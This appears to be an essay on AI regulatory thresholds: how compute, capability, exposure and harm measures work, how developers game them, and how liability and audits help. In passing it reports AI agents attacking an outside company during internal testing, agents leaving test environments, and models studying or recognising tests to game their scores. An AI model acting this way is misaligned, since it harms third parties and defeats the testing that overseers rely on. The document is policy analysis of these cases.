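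### The warning that did not prevent the attack

A defender of capability thresholds can argue that the thresholds worked and that the response to the warnings failed. OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity five months before the attack, and AISI published evidence that models were getting better at attacking networks two to three months before it.

This reply has considerable merit, because with five months' warning OpenAI could have isolated its tests more thoroughly and watched them more closely. Those steps required neither a new law nor a scientific advance. In a statement after the attack, quoted by KQED, OpenAI called for stronger cyber protections and monitoring during internal testing.

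But the reply also points to a flaw in the requirements OpenAI had attached to the High level. A High rating requires safeguards before release, but these agents attacked during an internal test. A model at High was already capable enough to be dangerous, while the framework's duties during development began at Critical. OpenAI could have fixed this without changing the level by requiring a secure test environment for any model that might be High.

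Capability testing also carries risks. To test whether agents can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to give them targets, tools and a goal, and often many attempts. Requiring more testing therefore gives a regulator earlier warnings but also creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. This is a reason to make tests secure, as laboratories are secured against accidents. It is a poor reason to test less, because customers would then be the first to discover what the agents can do.

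It is harder to say how good a predictor the rating was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI ran 100 cyber tests with High-rated agents between February and July, and one of them led to a break-in. The rating then had a precision of 1% as a prediction that a given test would go wrong. If checking the security of each test costs $50,000, the checks cost $5 million in total, which is a small price for preventing a serious attack. Cancelling all 100 tests would have cost much more and left OpenAI knowing less about its models. The rating was therefore probably good enough to justify the checks, but not a ban on testing.

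Within ten weeks of the attack, Newsom had ordered new recommendations, including measures from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. CalMatters attributes the change to growing public alarm. The February rating produced no comparable response from the state. Legislators evidently find an event more persuasive than a test score, even when both concern the same danger. A near miss can therefore be politically valuable even though it comes late, provided the public hears about it.

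Wiener, the state senator who wrote the vetoed bill, thinks the veto was a mistake, according to Pho. His bill would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was insecure. But OpenAI, which developed the agents, didn't know about the attack while it was happening, so nobody there would have had a reason to shut them down.

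### How much one cluster of cases can show

One case is enough to show that agents can attack an outside company during a test without being instructed to, which a sceptic could still have disputed before July. One case is also enough to expose a gap in a legal definition, because if SB 53 did not cover this attack, it would not cover another with the same facts.

Estimating a rate is much harder. "Dozens" of incidents sounds like a reasonable sample, but many of them share causes, such as similar models, similar tests and similar mistakes in isolating them. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the formula

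effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of cases and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for copies of the same case. If there were 24 incidents and ρ were 0.8, they would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. If ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about seven. Nobody has estimated ρ for these incidents, but it is unlikely to be close to zero when so many of them happened in the test environments of the same few companies.

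The cases also come disproportionately from tests in which agents were instructed to hack. An agent that writes code for a bank has different instructions, tools and supervision. It might be less likely to break into another company's servers, but it might do more damage if it did, because it would already have access to the bank's systems. The Medicare case shows that the danger extends to government services, but it is only one more case.

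In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. That is plausible, but a rising count of incidents won't prove it without the number of test runs, which only the developers know. If they disclosed, for example, that agents had left the test environment in 12 of 40,000 runs, a regulator could calculate a rate of 0.03% and check whether the next model's rate was lower.

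## How each kind of threshold can be gamed

Gaming a threshold means lowering the measured figure without reducing the danger. Most of the figures that thresholds depend on come from developers' own records, as would the number of escapes per test run, and a company whose duties depend on a figure has a reason to keep it low. For example, a developer could train a model as planned but leave part of the compute out of the total to stay below 10^26 FLOP. Halving the training run would not be gaming, because the model would probably be weaker and so somewhat less dangerous.

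### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Compute and capability rose together while developers had no legal reason to limit compute. A compute threshold gives them one, so the relationship may break down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail under such pressure.

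| Variant | What goes wrong | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores on an imperfect measure also chooses luck and error | The ten models with the best scores on a hacking test do worse, on average, when testers repeat it |
| Extremal | The measure moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds | Compute predicts the ability of ordinary pretrained models, but not of one improved mostly by reasoning training |
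| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without changing whatever made it a good sign | A developer trains a chatbot to give longer answers because good answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the measure | A developer reports one training run as two smaller ones |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

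Only the adversarial variant requires somebody to work against the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional errors unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them as the easiest to deal with, because a regulator who knows how noisy a test is can discount the scores. If half the variation in scores is noise, a model that scores 20 points above average is probably about 10 points better than average. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and what it is meant to track changes sharply outside the observed range.

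A regulator can also give people a reason to game a measure by attaching a reward to it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A law that relaxed the rules for developers who reported few incidents would reward those who kept poor records.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but called it plausible that later systems would. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be studying how the test was scored. This suggests that a regulator may now have to consider gaming by the model as well as by its developer.

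### Avoidance and honest progress

A developer whose training methods improve can also stay below a compute threshold without making a safer model. Heim and Koessler consider this natural progress rather than circumvention. The regulator misses the same danger whether a company hides part of a training run or finds a better algorithm. A fine makes sense in the first case, but in the second the regulator has to change the threshold.

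It is hard to tell from a single model whether a developer stayed below a compute threshold because its methods improved or because it was avoiding the threshold, since that depends on what it would have done without one. It is easier with many models, because better methods reduce the compute for models of all sizes, while avoidance produces a cluster just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and 14 models were trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator should be more suspicious if 12 of them were below the threshold than if seven were.

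Anthropic said that some of its 2026 models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This looks more like progress than evasion, because a company that only wanted to escape the law could have stayed just below that threshold. But Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would settle the question.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is difficult to game because, with the same methods, a developer who uses less of it gets a less capable model. This argument is strong for the largest models but much weaker for those slightly above a threshold, which need only a small cut to fall below it. Under the scaling law given earlier, with a = 0.05, cutting a run from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP would raise the model's loss above the floor by about 12%. Cutting a run from 1.05 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 would raise it by only 0.3%, and the developer would no longer have to follow the American rules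 for that model.

### French firms with 49 employees

A study of bunching among AI models would need compute figures that most developers keep secret. Economists have better data on French firms, which take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and sharing profits with their staff.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50 in French tax data. Firms also tended to stay at 49. About 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47. The economists compared firm sizes with the smooth distribution they would expect without the rules, and inferred that firms whose best size was between 50 and 58 employees were keeping themselves at 49. They estimated that the rules cost as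 much as a 2.3% tax on labour and, through their effects on wages and jobs, reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, suggest that firms under-report their headcount, which is less expensive than limiting hiring. Employers supplied the headcounts in the tax data. When the researchers calculated the same measure from payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. The share that under-declared by exactly one jumped at 50 employees, and the share that under-declared by exactly two jumped at 51. Honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

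Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it explained much, because France threatened heavy fines for lying and employed about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found that annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms really did stay small by having existing staff work more instead of hiring. The two teams disagree about whether payroll-based headcounts show a jump at 50. But the step-by-step pattern of under-declaring is strong evidence that much of the spike came from misreporting. If so, the rules may have cost the economy much less than 3.4% of GDP. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) reach the same conclusion in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*.

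The difference between the two sets of records matters for AI. Employers risked heavy fines for errors in the payroll declaration, but an error in the tax form's headcount brought no tax penalty and inspectors had little interest in it. Yet that headcount was often the only public information about a firm's size, so unions and employees relied on it. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49. The legal duty depended on the real workforce, but in practice firms complied according to the number they had declared.

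### What counts towards a model's compute

A developer may be able to stay under a compute threshold without lying if the law leaves room for a favourable way of counting. The law may, for example, leave unclear what counts as a single training run. If a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no single stage exceeds a threshold of 10^26. The EU addresses this in Recital 111 of the AI Act by adding together the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other methods of improving a model before its release.

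Cumulative counting is harder to apply when many companies modify the same model. Heim and Koessler object that developers fine-tune a model many times, and that remeasuring every version, and possibly retesting and reporting it again, would be extremely burdensome. Cumulative counting would also bring many more companies under the law.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule exempts a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records but covers a company that substantially rebuilds one. Because it measures compute rather than the effect of the change, it could also exempt a company that removed a model's safeguards with very little training.

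The remaining gap is distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 included distilled models in its definition of a frontier model if they had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger model. The student model described earlier, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the output of a teacher above the threshold, could therefore count as a frontier model itself.

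That wording would close much of the gap, but someone would have to decide how similar the two models' capabilities must be. A student that matched 97% of its teacher's performance would presumably qualify, while one that matched 70% might not. The clause may not have lasted, because New York later amended the Act to follow California's law more closely, and California's definition has no distillation clause.

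### Users, tests and injuries

Exposure thresholds are easier to avoid, because a company can often divide its customers without changing its product. Heron had 12,000 business customers. If its developer sold it under two names, with 6,000 customers each, neither product would reach the EU's figure of 10,000, but all 12,000 businesses would still depend on the same model. A regulator can prevent this by counting everyone who uses the underlying model.

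Splitting a company takes more effort. Garicano and colleagues point out that a French firm that splits in two has to file separate accounts, show that each part operates independently and give up some control. They found the break at 50 employees among stand-alone firms too, so splitting can't explain all of it. The break was weaker when they added subsidiaries together, which suggests that some groups did split. California's revenue threshold counts a developer's affiliates for this reason.

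With capability thresholds, the developer usually chooses the test. Heron completes the practice attack 12% of the time, so if testers make only five attempts, there is a 53% chance that all of them fail. If they make 50, the chance is about 0.2%. The developer could truthfully report "no successful attacks" after the shorter test, and an outsider might not be able to tell whether it was trying to save money or avoid a high rating. Heim and Koessler want testers to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements so that they see everything a model can do. A regulator could also set a minimum number of attempts and let outsiders repeat the test.

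A company can also design a product to meet a standard only during tests. In 2015, US regulators found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. Volkswagen programmed the deception, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it, but measurements in ordinary use can expose either behaviour.

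A harm threshold can fail because nobody looks for the harm. A developer that keeps few logs will discover few incidents, and if its reporting deadline starts only at discovery, it has little reason to look for them quickly. If the definition of an incident is narrow, the developer can also lawfully leave out harms that fall outside it.

A reporting system can miss most cases of harm even without fraud, as happens in medicine. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for patients harmed by a drug and checked how many of the cases had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of cases had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

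At 94% under-reporting, ten reports represent about 167 injuries. The chatbot that injures 80 users a year would take about seven and a half months to reach a threshold of three reports, instead of two weeks. A regulator can't correct for this by multiplying the reports by a standard factor, because the right factor is about 5.6 if 82% of cases go unreported and 50 if 98% do.

These rates may not apply to AI. Doctors often can't tell whether a drug or the illness caused a symptom, while an AI developer may have a log of what its model did. Large developers also face fines for failing to report. But a developer is reporting its own product, whereas a doctor is usually reporting someone else's. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that health professionals' knowledge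 and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting. Training and an easier form might bring in some reports that a fine would not.

### Audits, fines and safe harbours

Fines deter deliberate misreporting only if the company thinks somebody might catch it. On money alone, a false report doesn't pay if

chance of detection × fine > cost avoided

Suppose a developer avoids a $1 million safety review by understating its compute. New York's Act as signed allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. At that maximum, any chance of detection above 10% would have made the expected fine larger than the saving. According to Mondaq, the governor negotiated the maximum down to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine would only cancel out the saving on a first violation, even if detection were certain. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost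 much more, but a regulator that relies on fines this small needs frequent audits and a way to make companies correct their figures.

An auditor can compare the declared compute with training logs, repeat a sample of capability tests and search customer complaints for unreported injuries. Choosing some companies at random would also help, because a regulator who audits only those that report problems gives companies a reason to report fewer. As signed, New York's Act required annual independent audits and required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. According to Mondaq's analysis, it was unclear whether the amendments would keep the audit requirement.

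Employees may know about a false figure long before an auditor does. The Act as signed prohibited retaliation against employees who told their employer or the attorney general about activities that might pose an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. That might not protect an engineer who knows only that the company left a training stage out of its compute total, since it's hard to present a wrong number as a risk to life. The Act separately forbade knowingly false statements in required documents. Extending the protection to anyone who reports such a statement would make it much more useful against gaming.

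A safe harbour encourages companies to come forward by reducing or removing the penalty for those that report promptly. US aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who reports a violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved an accident. An AI version could waive the fine for a late report or a mistake in a compute total if the developer corrected the problem before anyone else found it. It should leave victims free to sue, because otherwise a developer could report injuries instead of paying to prevent them.

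### Whether compute is the hardest signal to fake

Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to circumvent depends partly on outside verification, which Ansari finds doesn't yet exist. The EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and none had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find out whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

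The table compares the evidence that could expose a false figure.

| Signal | Who usually supplies the figure | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer | Cloud bills, chip records, electricity use |
| Capability | The developer, sometimes a government tester | A repeat of the test by somebody else |
| Exposure | The developer and businesses that resell the model | Customer surveys, company accounts |
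| Harm | The developer, victims and journalists | Hospital records, complaints, the affected organisation's logs |

Compute is probably not the hardest of these measures to fake today. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat a capability test, and a developer can't easily hide an injury that the victim has already made public. Compute could become the hardest to fake, because a large training run leaves physical and financial traces that a company would struggle to erase. At the chip speed used earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, and somebody has to supply the chips and electricity.

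Cloud companies already record much of this to bill their customers, including the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips were connected. Ansari rates such records as usable now. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, and did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

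These checks would catch a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute, but they would not reliably catch one that understated its total by 6%, because chip-hours alone can leave the number of operations uncertain by a factor of two to four. An auditor would need the training logs to detect the smaller discrepancy. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so regulators would have to combine the providers' records.

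When developers own their data centres, a regulator can tell from electricity use that a large cluster is busy, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Meters built into the chips could eventually count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain suitable counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Until then, a regulator would have to send inspectors to these developers or take their word for how much training compute they used.

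## Which threshold suits which decision

Developers can game every kind of threshold, but a regulator still has to decide which models to examine and which to stop. Much of the disagreement about compute and harm thresholds is over whether it is worse to act too early or too late.

### The argument for acting early

People who want a threshold to apply before release rely on three premises:

1. Some harms from AI would be irreversible.
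2. The first case could be the catastrophe itself, with no smaller case to learn from.
3. Developers and governments have the most influence over a model before people start using it.

Few people dispute that some harms from AI would be irreversible, but delay can also do irreversible harm. If a rule holds back a model that would have helped chemists find a cancer drug, some patients will die waiting. Supporters of early action can reply that a two-month test delays the drug by only about two months, while an engineered virus could kill people for years. That reply supports testing but does little to justify an open-ended ban. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) says he thinks the word "pause" is misleading. He sees little reason to expect dramatic progress in controlling AI soon, so a restriction that lasts as long as regulators are worried could last a very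 long time.

Disasters usually have precursors, which is an objection to the premise about the first case. A valve stuck open at Davis-Besse before one did at Three Mile Island, and this year's agent intrusions were a warning without a catastrophe. But the premise is considerably stronger for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, because failed biological attacks can leave fewer traces. A failed cyberattack often leaves logs on the target's computers, whereas if a terrorist follows a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen and fails, there may be nothing for an analyst to count.

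In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using compute to decide which training runs need a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually a regulator's approval, before they start. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and he considers that untenable when the model could do serious harm or somebody could steal it. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and Anthropic's account of its 2026 models suggests that they have.

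Hanson objects that people mostly learn to control things by observing examples and trying to control them, which is hard if none exist. This is a strong objection to banning training but a weaker one to a threshold before release, because a developer can study a finished model in a secure laboratory, or offer it to 100 vetted customers, while the model is still easy to withdraw.

### The argument for waiting

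The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. People have been bad at forecasting the dangers of AI.
2. Early rules entrench mistakes and protect large firms.
3. Courts and agencies can act once there is proof of harm.

Forecasters have a poor record, but they have erred in both directions. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could happen within months, so some of them must be wrong. Cotra, the METR researcher, has repeatedly underestimated AI. Uncertainty can also increase the expected danger. If an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher, the expected chance is the average of 0.1% and 10%, or about 5%.

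This reply is weaker if forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, so it helps when they make predictions people can check. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worried in mid-September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he said "could" and gave no probability, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if no such attack happened by September 2027, when the period ends.

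Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers can act on predicted harm as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. The comparison somewhat overstates how well people can predict harm from AI. Physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, but nobody has a comparable theory for converting a score on a virology test into an expected number of deaths.

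Hanson argues that early rules entrench mistakes. In his view, regulation has worked best when it responded to concrete examples of things going wrong, worse when it responded to vague fears, and badly where technology could change a lot, because it tends to block the change. He also expects AI rules to spread, because the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has, by his estimate, fallen roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years, so a regulator that wanted to control a fixed level of ability would have to watch more and more firms. Hanson fears it could end up overseeing most software.

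A compute threshold can limit that burden, at least for a while. Transformer argued in 2024 that without compute thresholds, regulators would have to demand expensive capability tests from every developer, which would ruin many startups and help the largest companies. Waiting can also entrench mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues describe how early technical decisions about the internet persisted even as their risks emerged. But Hanson is probably right that agencies seldom shrink by themselves. It would therefore be better to give the rules an expiry date than to promise a review, because legislators would then have to vote to keep them.

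Recent events give some support to the remaining premise, that courts and agencies can act on proof. Ofcom opened its investigation of X two weeks after the surge in Grok images began, and California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the July attack. But proof is useful only if someone can find the person or company that caused the harm, win the case and collect the money.

### When lawsuits are enough

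*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives conditions for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it. Lawsuits work best when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, could pay for all the harm they cause, and expect their victims to sue. The choice also depends on what each system costs to run. Lawsuits cost little when nothing goes wrong, while a regulator has to spend money checking safe companies.

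A developer that cares only about money will compare the cost of a precaution with what it expects to pay in court:

expected payment = chance of harm × chance of a successful suit × (harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the developer has $100 billion in assets, and victims have a 50% chance of winning a suit. The developer would expect to pay $50 billion, or 5% of the damage. A $200 million precaution that cut the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would lose money by taking it.

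Suppose a biased hiring tool assesses 500,000 applicants and unfairly rejects 10,000 of them, who each lose $5,000 on average. The total harm is $50 million, and a developer with $300 million in annual revenue could probably pay that much in compensation. But no applicant would spend $50,000 on a lawsuit to recover $5,000, and most would never learn why they were rejected. A joint claim by all 10,000 would be worth pursuing if somebody could show them the pattern of unfair rejections.

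| Shavell's condition | Biological attack | Biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Developers know the model; governments know more about pathogens and terrorists | The developer and employers, who have the records |
| Can the injurer pay? | No | Usually |
| Is a lawsuit likely? | Not if nobody can trace the attack to a model | Only if applicants can see the pattern and sue together |
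| What would regulation cost? | Little, if it covers a few dozen developers | A lot, if inspectors check every employer |

The conditions clearly favour safety rules for the biological attack, and they favour lawsuits for the hiring tool. To make those lawsuits possible, a rule should require employers to publish the share of applicants they accept from each group. The rule would have to apply to small models too, because a hiring tool of any size can be biased.

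Lawsuits have some use even for a biological attack. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators don't know enough about the risk and injurers may escape a suit or be unable to pay. A developer might know that its model can help with a pathogen missing from the government's test. If passing the test protected the developer from lawsuits, it would have less reason to fix the problem.

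### Knowledge and control

The arguments for acting early and for waiting each rest on one half of the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge (1980) wrote in *The social control of technology* that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). He observed that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are apparent, society often depends on the technology too much to control it easily.

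*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology gets harder to control over time because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it and those who benefit from it resist restrictions. If Heron had been cancelled in January, its developer would have lost a planned training run, but nobody had any evidence against the model then. By the following February, a patient had been injured and 12,000 businesses were using the model. If replacing Heron cost each business $50,000, withdrawing it would cost them $600 million in total, and many would presumably complain to their legislators.

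Collingridge's dilemma has partial solutions. A capability test provides information about a model while it is still easy to control. A developer can also keep some control after release by running the model on its own servers, where it can change or withdraw the model within hours. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem, and preferred technologies and decisions that people could correct later. Publishing a model's weights is harder to correct than selling access to it, because nobody can recall the copies. A regulator should therefore want more evidence of safety before an open release than before a hosted one.

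Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a version of the same problem, using the International AI Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma". SB 53 eases it somewhat by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence for officials to check.

This is a sensible answer to the dilemma, since disclosure burdens developers much less than a ban. But the law covers only developers above its compute threshold, so if smaller developers caused most of the harm, California could learn little about that harm even if it ran the system perfectly.

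### What experts think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data on expert opinion. In September and October 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it to respond to 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They answered on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

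| Statement, in short | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Nobody should use compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
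| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Of the 98 statements, the one the experts disagreed on most was whether any threshold should use training compute (standard deviation 0.97). They disagreed almost as much about using capability thresholds to pause development, so replacing compute with capability wouldn't end the dispute.

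Respondents' views also seem to depend on where they work. Those from the private sector averaged −0.17 on using compute to select systems for scrutiny, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. They may be defending their employers' interests, or they may know more about how models work. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Schuett and colleagues call their survey results suggestive rather than authoritative. They never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and the questions may have implied that they were. Schuett also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, whose recommendations resemble several of the survey's statements. However, respondents gave only lukewarm support (0.56) to that paper's main proposal, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. The survey also predates this year's agent intrusions, which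 may have changed some respondents' minds.

The team also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds used only alongside other kinds of threshold, three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, and four strongly opposed them.

Bommasani and colleagues agree with the majority that governments should not use training compute alone. They conclude that it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. They find thresholds based on risk tests and observed impact promising because these measure something closer to what lawmakers care about. But they ask which tests are trustworthy enough, and note that developers may not know what impact their models have.

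Press coverage has often treated the two kinds of threshold as rivals. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on the system's actual risks. Transformer replied that a regulator needs some way to choose which models to test for those risks. The regulator can use compute to choose the models, then set restrictions based on the test results. Transformer's argument is strongest for what it calls "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon acquire, because a count of past injuries can't reveal them.

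### Using compute and capability together

In the 200-model example, the high compute threshold flagged eight of the ten dangerous models, and the low one flagged all ten. To see how much the combination helps, suppose the regulator gives every model above the threshold a capability test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | High threshold, then test | Low threshold, then test | Test all 200 |
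|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 30 | 80 | 200 |
| Dangerous models caught, on average | 7.2 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless models flagged, on average | 1.1 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Overall sensitivity | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| Overall precision | 87% | 72% | 49% |

With compute alone, precision was 27% at the high threshold and 12.5% at the low one. The test raises both figures greatly and makes the low threshold much cheaper to use. If each test costs $1 million, lowering the threshold costs another $50 million and catches 1.8 more dangerous models, which is about $28 million for each additional model caught.

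If the regulator bans every model that fails the test, and each harmless model lost costs $500 million, lowering the threshold costs $1.25 billion in total. That is about $700 million for each extra dangerous model caught, compared with $12 billion when the regulator banned models on compute alone.

Testing all 200 models would cost $120 million more than testing the 80 above the low threshold. It would catch no additional dangerous models, because all ten are among the 80, and it would wrongly flag another six harmless ones. This supports Transformer's claim that a filter avoids a lot of useless testing. But a real regulator can't be sure that every dangerous model is above the low threshold.

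A better test can't make up for a threshold that is too high. At the high threshold, two of the dangerous models are never tested, so even a perfect test would raise sensitivity only from 72% to 80%. At the low threshold, a perfect test would raise it from 90% to 100%. Test quality still matters. If models learned to recognise the test and it caught only 60% of the dangerous models that took it, overall sensitivity would fall to 48% at the high threshold and 60% at the low one.

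A high compute threshold can leave out vulnerable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold of 10^26. Yet a US government testing centre had found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Tests can measure that weakness, but California's law gives nobody a reason to test models below the threshold.

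On average, the high threshold combined with the test misses 2.8 dangerous models, and the low threshold combined with the test misses one. A harm report can still reveal these models, but only after they have hurt someone, and only if the duty to report applies to models of every size. The state laws would therefore have to drop their compute condition.

### Matching the signal to the decision

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. The table does this for four decisions.

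| Decision | Main signal | Other useful signals | Errors to tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to cover | A low compute threshold | Research spending; a separate rule for biology models; power to add individual models | Many false alarms, if duties are light |
| When to test | Crossing the compute threshold | A new version or new tools; rapid growth in users; a near miss | Some false alarms, if testers have time |
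| When to stop | A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | Loss of control; serious injury | Few of either kind, since both are expensive |
| When to revise the rules | Harm and near-miss reports on models of any size | Random tests below the compute threshold; gains in training efficiency | False alarms that prompt a review, but not a new law |

Compute is good enough for deciding which developers to cover while the duties are light. If the duties become heavy, the threshold for them should depend on more than compute. The FRONTIER Act reserves its full licensing scheme for developers in its top size tier, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, but a company's size is no guide to what its models can do.

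Models need testing after release as well as before it. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for checking models before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and after each new version (1.30). Support was lower for checking before training (0.46), when there is no model to test. Exposure is useful here because growth in users can prompt another test. If Heron went from 12,000 business customers to 100,000 in a month, a weakness that testers had considered minor in July might need reassessing.

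People who want to slow AI development also use capability to decide when to stop. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when developers create AIs above a specified level of capability. They call their proposals tentative. This limit is hard to enforce with a single test after training, because the developer has already created the model by then. The regulator would need tests during training, and would need to use compute or another early signal to choose which training runs to watch.

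The experts agreed that companies should pause if a model crosses a red line, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27). Support for pausing was lower (0.83) when a model crosses an ordinary capability threshold and the company can't make it safe enough. The average answer was exactly zero on whether to automatically block a model whose estimated risk is too high. That caution makes sense while risk estimates are so unreliable. Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates improve.

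Harm data are most useful for revising the rules, because a report that comes too late to prevent one harm can still improve the threshold for the next model. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the measure as well as its value, and the pattern of reports can help regulators decide which to change. If most of the dangerous models that the regulator missed were just below the compute threshold, lowering it would probably help. If they were spread across all levels of compute, no compute threshold would separate them from the harmless ones, and the regulator would need a different measure.
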